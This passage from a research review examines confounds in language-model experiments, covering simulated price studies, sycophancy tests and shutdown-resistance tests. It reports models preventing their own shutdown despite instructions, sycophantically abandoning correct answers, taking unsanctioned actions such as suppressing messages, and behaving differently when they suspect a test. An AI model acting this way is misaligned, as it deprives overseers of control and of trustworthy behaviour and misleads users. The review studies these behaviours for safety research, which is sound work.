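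So the information can correct the curve without the new role. Kong and colleagues' introduction describes the prices only as "systematically varied", not as random, so the model may only need to know that a strange price is deliberate. It is still unclear how much the role contributed to Gui and Toubia's result. A researcher could find out by testing each role, customer and forecaster, with and without the information about prices.

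### Fine-tuning on real answers

Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which means training it further, on their human survey. They divided the products into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth, so that a model might learn from drinks and snacks and then predict purchases of pet food. In a second version, they added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases. These are misleading about demand because they contain no decisions not to buy. The table gives the mean absolute error:

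| Training data and prompt | Tested with blinded prompt | Tested with unblinded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Human data made far more difference than unblinding. With the survey alone, unblinding at both stages reduced the error from 0.134 to 0.113. It helped much more with the Amazon records, where the error fell from 0.233 to 0.120.

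Gui and Toubia suggest that information about the experiment's design helps determine which data a model relies on. But the Amazon records used the same "customer" instruction as the blinded survey, so a model trained on both learned to answer "purchase" often under that instruction. Any different instruction might let the model distinguish the two sources. A useful control would label the survey data with an arbitrary code that doesn't mention randomisation. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from labelling the data rather than explaining the experiment.

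### What disclosure might cost

Gui and Toubia's advice conflicts with *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which reviews 576 simulations of social behaviour and recommends withholding an experiment's hypothesis and design from simulated participants. Otherwise, a model may produce the result it associates with the experiment. Withholding them is not always enough, though, since six recent models correctly identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases when shown the instructions from these studies.

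Naming an experiment in the prompt can change the result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, adapted Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. The model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but followed it in 83.3% of trials when the prompt said that this was a replication of the Asch experiment. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt.

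This is a particular worry for price experiments, because economics textbooks say that demand falls as prices rise. A model that learns a study varies the price may reproduce the textbook curve without simulating shoppers any better. The shop experiment can't rule this out, since people behaved as the textbooks predict.

Kong and colleagues also simulated a crowdfunding game, which is a harder test. Inventors can promise investors a bonus if a project fails to attract enough funding. Among people, good projects got funded more often when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when chance decided. GPT-4o produced the opposite result, even after Kong and colleagues explained the design. It matched the human result only when they also told it how to reason about the probabilities and payoffs. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the human result with only the explanation of the design.

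## Sycophancy and shutdown tests: is it the motive or the wording?

The simulated shop experiment measures how purchases respond to price. Safety researchers use the same kind of experiment to infer a model's dispositions, such as a tendency to please users or to protect itself. They edit a prompt so that the suspected motive should matter more, then check whether the model behaves differently. But the edit usually makes off-target changes to the prompt too.

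### An objection that also names an answer

Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to go along with a user's stated view, even if that means giving up a correct answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured it by objecting to the answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. The objection came either in-context, after the model's answer in the same conversation, or preemptively, with the question in a new conversation. On mathematics, the models were sycophantic in 61.75% of preemptive cases and 56.52% of in-context ones, and Fanous and colleagues attributed the gap to timing. They found no significant difference on the medical questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) still uses both formats.

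Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that SycEval's in-context and preemptive objections differ in wording as well as timing. The simplest in-context objection, "I think you are wrong are you sure?", names no alternative answer. In the preemptive version, the user asks why the answer is, say, B. SycEval's stronger objections add a claim of expertise, then an invented justification, and finally an invented citation. The in-context objections name an answer only once they include the justification, whereas the preemptive ones always name one.

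An invented example shows how this can mislead. A researcher wants to know whether pressure makes a model give up correct answers. Her mild prompt is "Are you sure?" and her forceful one is "I teach this subject, and the answer is 42." The claim of authority is the pressure she has in mind, but the forceful prompt also names an answer. Suppose the model gives up its answer at these rates:

| | No answer named | Answer named |
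|---|---|---|
| No claim of authority | 20% | 50% |
| Claim of authority | 20% | 50% |

She tests only the top-left and bottom-right prompts, so she reports that pressure raises the rate by 30 points. The full table shows that the claim of authority has no effect and that naming an answer accounts for the whole increase.

A factorial design tests every combination, so it can separate the two effects and show whether one depends on the other. If the bottom-right rate were 70%, the claim of authority would add 20 points when the user named an answer and none when the user did not, so no single number would describe the effect of pressure.

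### Naming and timing apart

Gupta and colleagues added the comparison that SycEval lacked, an in-context objection that begins "I think the answer is" and names one. Comparing it with the original in-context objection shows the effect of naming, and comparing it with the preemptive objection shows the effect of timing. They tested three small open models, taking 20 answers per question for each version. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others used SycEval's own datasets and free-form answers. Their main measure, the follow rate, is the share of final answers that match the one the user asserts. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and the first column is the sum of the other two, apart from rounding:

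| Model and format | Preemptive instead of in-context, as in SycEval | Naming an answer | Timing, with an answer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.4 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

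In three of the five rows, the effect of timing reverses once both objections name an answer. For Llama's free-form answers, naming an answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 points for the simplest objection and by 47.5 points when the user also claimed expertise. As a check, at the two objection strengths where SycEval's template already names an answer, naming it again made no significant difference (5.9 and 4.3 points).

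However, the follow rate exaggerates how much naming an answer weakens a model's resistance, because a model that isn't given the target answer can match it only by chance or by working it out. On multiple-choice questions that Llama had first answered correctly, an objection that named no answer led to a wrong answer 29.3% of the time, but the published figures imply that it led to the target answer only about 12% of the time. When the objection named the target, these rates were 59.2% and about 58%. Naming therefore raised the rate of wrong answers by 30 points and the rate of target answers by 46, so about a third of the larger increase came from telling the model which wrong answer to choose.

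Qwen3-4B did not give up correct multiple-choice answers more often when the user named an answer (1.0%) than when the user did not (2.0%). The entire increase came from questions it had first got wrong, where the user named the right answer. Accepting a correct answer may be sycophantic or a sensible response to new information, so Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of change separately.

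The reversed effect of timing is less certain than the effect of naming, because the wording still differs between the two named versions. In the free-form test, the in-context user says "I think the answer is" X, while the preemptive user says "I have seen it claimed" that the answer is X. A model that goes along with users' own views would be less likely to follow the second user, whenever the claim arrived. Kim and Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* provides some independent support for an effect of timing. They found that models endorse a user's counterargument more often when it comes as a follow-up than when they see both arguments together.

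A fourth version, a preemptive objection that names no answer, is also missing. A user could say, "You will probably get this wrong, so are you sure you can answer it?", although Gupta and colleagues argue that an objection made before the model has answered must assert an alternative. Without this version, we know the effect of timing only when the user names an answer, and the effect of naming an answer only after the model has answered.

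### Where the instruction goes

The second confound is the position of an instruction about how to answer. Benchmarks often ask for short replies so that a program can grade them, and SycEval puts this request in the objection. Gupta and colleagues moved the same words into the original question, with and without a named answer, which gives a complete 2 × 2 design. These are the follow rates for Llama's free-form answers:

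| | Instruction in the objection | Instruction in the question |
|---|---|---|
| No answer named | 32.3% | 27.2% |
| Answer named | 78.1% | 73.5% |

Moving the instruction lowers the rate by about five points in both rows, and naming an answer raises it by about 46 points in both columns, so neither effect depends much on the other. This does not hold for questions that Llama had first answered correctly. On those, moving the instruction reduced wrong answers from 54.7% to 42.8% when the user named no answer, but they rose slightly, from 79.5% to 81.8%, when the user named one. For Qwen3-4B, moving the instruction had no effect when the user named no answer, and an equivalence test ruled out an effect larger than 4.5 points.

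On the same 36 multiple-choice questions, moving a stricter instruction made Qwen2.5-3B give up correct answers more often, by 19.0 points, and Qwen3-4B less often, by 7.8 points. A benchmark could therefore rank the two models differently depending on where it puts the instruction. The instruction's wording also changed slightly when it moved, so the free-form test isolates the effect of position better, although its effects are smaller.

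With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Gupta and colleagues use Holm's correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. When they treat 41 comparisons as one family, 17 remain significant. The difference between the two models in the multiple-choice position test comes 18th and fails, because its p-value of 0.0059 exceeds the threshold of 0.0021.

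They prefer a family of six main tests, which leaves out repeated runs and control comparisons. The threshold for the position result is then 0.0167, and five of the six tests remain significant. Under the strict correction, the naming effect remains significant, but the reversal of timing does so only for Llama. The case for the multiple-choice position effect depends on which tests one groups into a family.

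These results do not rule out sycophancy. The models gave up correct answers under every kind of objection, though Qwen3-4B rarely did on multiple-choice questions. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, so we cannot tell from these results how much of the gap SycEval originally measured on larger commercial models came from naming.

### Shutdown and unfinished work

A similar dispute concerns why some models prevent their own shutdown. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes tests in which a model works through a series of maths problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will trigger a shutdown. Some models prevented the shutdown, even after explicit instructions to allow it. One reading is that these models were motivated by self-preservation. Another is that their instructions conflicted, because a model that allows the shutdown cannot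 finish the maths.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested these readings on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model complied at once:

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one was announced | 84% |
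| That allowing it took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the maths | 100% |

The model complied in 7% of runs, but it did not necessarily try to prevent the shutdown in the other 93%, because any other next step counted as a failure to comply, even a harmless one such as submitting its answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with the clearer instructions and in every run where the shutdown came after the maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

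The clearer instructions changed the order of priority and also told the model to keep asking for the next problem. The second change was made because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from explaining how to comply.

The test of the replacement threat was also unlikely to detect an effect, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the threat only to instructions that already produced 100% compliance. Those clear instructions could have overridden a modest effect. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because the rate could have moved in either direction.

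Palisade Research had also tried clearer instructions, which did not completely stop the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's prompts in their own environment and confirmed that these worked less well than their own. They take this as further evidence that the behaviour depends on wording. Palisade describes the models as resisting in order to continue pursuing their goals, and does not attribute this to a survival instinct either. It suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks.

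The remaining disagreement is about what it shows when a model resists shutdown to finish a task. In the comments below the post, one critic argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model that resists in order to finish its maths is already following the reasoning that makes advanced AI dangerous. In the critic's view, a clear instruction merely outweighs that reasoning in one case, and developers cannot anticipate every case. The reply was that it matters a great deal whether the goal comes from the prompt or from the model itself, because people can limit a goal they have set. Both sides can accept the rates in the table. The experiment is evidence against a strong drive to survive regardless of the task, but it can't show how a model would behave with a goal that no instruction overrides.

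Another commenter thought the instruction behind the 84% was already clear, and compared the model to someone sitting a maths quiz who has agreed to give up their pen when asked. It would be odd for that person to hide the pen. Rajamanoharan and Nanda answer that the model often treats the situation more like an escape room, where getting round the announcement might be the real puzzle. With no advance instructions, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. With the instruction to allow a shutdown, this share rose to 89%. But these figures leave out the runs where Gemini complied. If it raised the possibility just as often in those runs, doing so may have had no effect on compliance.

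### When a threat looks like a test

Varying many features of a scenario independently can separate the effect of a threat to the model from the effect of conflicting instructions. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features this way in 11 simulated workplaces, with 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. They measured how each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions against human intentions, such as suppressing a message. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5% to about 10%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

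Giving the model a goal, or making its goal conflict with people's, usually increased such behaviour. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Changing whether the action would achieve anything had little effect. This is some evidence against a calculated attempt at self-preservation, although the models may have missed the change, which was often subtle. The effect of goal conflict on stronger models came largely from one workplace, where they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an email as instructed.

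Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that the way researchers find such scenarios can exaggerate the effect of an edit. Suppose a researcher rewrites a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. She may have picked that version partly because the model happened to misbehave unusually often when she tested it, so the rate would tend to fall on a second test even if the threat made no difference. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of features.

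Varying a feature independently doesn't stop the model from making inferences about it, as GPT-4o-mini did about prices. Goal conflicts and threats raised the odds that three Claude 4.5 models would say they might be in a test, at most roughly doubling them. Suspicion of a test is then an off-target change that can distort the estimated effect of a threat. Suppose a model misbehaves in 15% of runs when it believes the scenario and 5% when it suspects a test, whether or not there is a threat. If a threat raises the share of suspicious runs from 30% to 46%, which doubles the odds, the overall rate of misbehaviour falls from 12% to 10.4%. The threat would seem to improve behaviour slightly, and the same shift would cancel out a real increase of 1.6 points if there were one.

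An experiment in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) may have this problem. The researchers asked models to help with safety research on either themselves or another model, treating the first case as a threat of replacement. The threat generally made a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of the scenario, but removing the threat did not change how often models refused overall. The threat may not have affected refusals, or the extra suspicion may have offset its effect.

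Researchers have not settled whether suspecting a test changes how models behave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, but cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating the effect in their data but found the evidence too weak.

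A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if the aim is to predict behaviour in real use. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as fake-looking files. If a real request to retrain the model would seem just as much like a test, the experiment may still predict the response to that request, but it would not show that the model responded out of self-preservation.

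Suspicion is also difficult to measure. Researchers can ask the model afterwards whether it suspected a test, as a manipulation check, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer does not show whether the model recognised the test while it was working. Telling the model that the situation is real may not remove its suspicion. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), text written in the style of AI researchers made models more likely to indicate that they were in an evaluation, even when the prompt said they were serving real users.

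A researcher can't solve the problem by keeping only the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, either. If a threat makes cautious runs more likely to mention a test, then after she discards the runs that mention one, the remaining runs will be less cautious with the threat than without it. The threat would then appear to cause misbehaviour even if it changed only which runs she kept.
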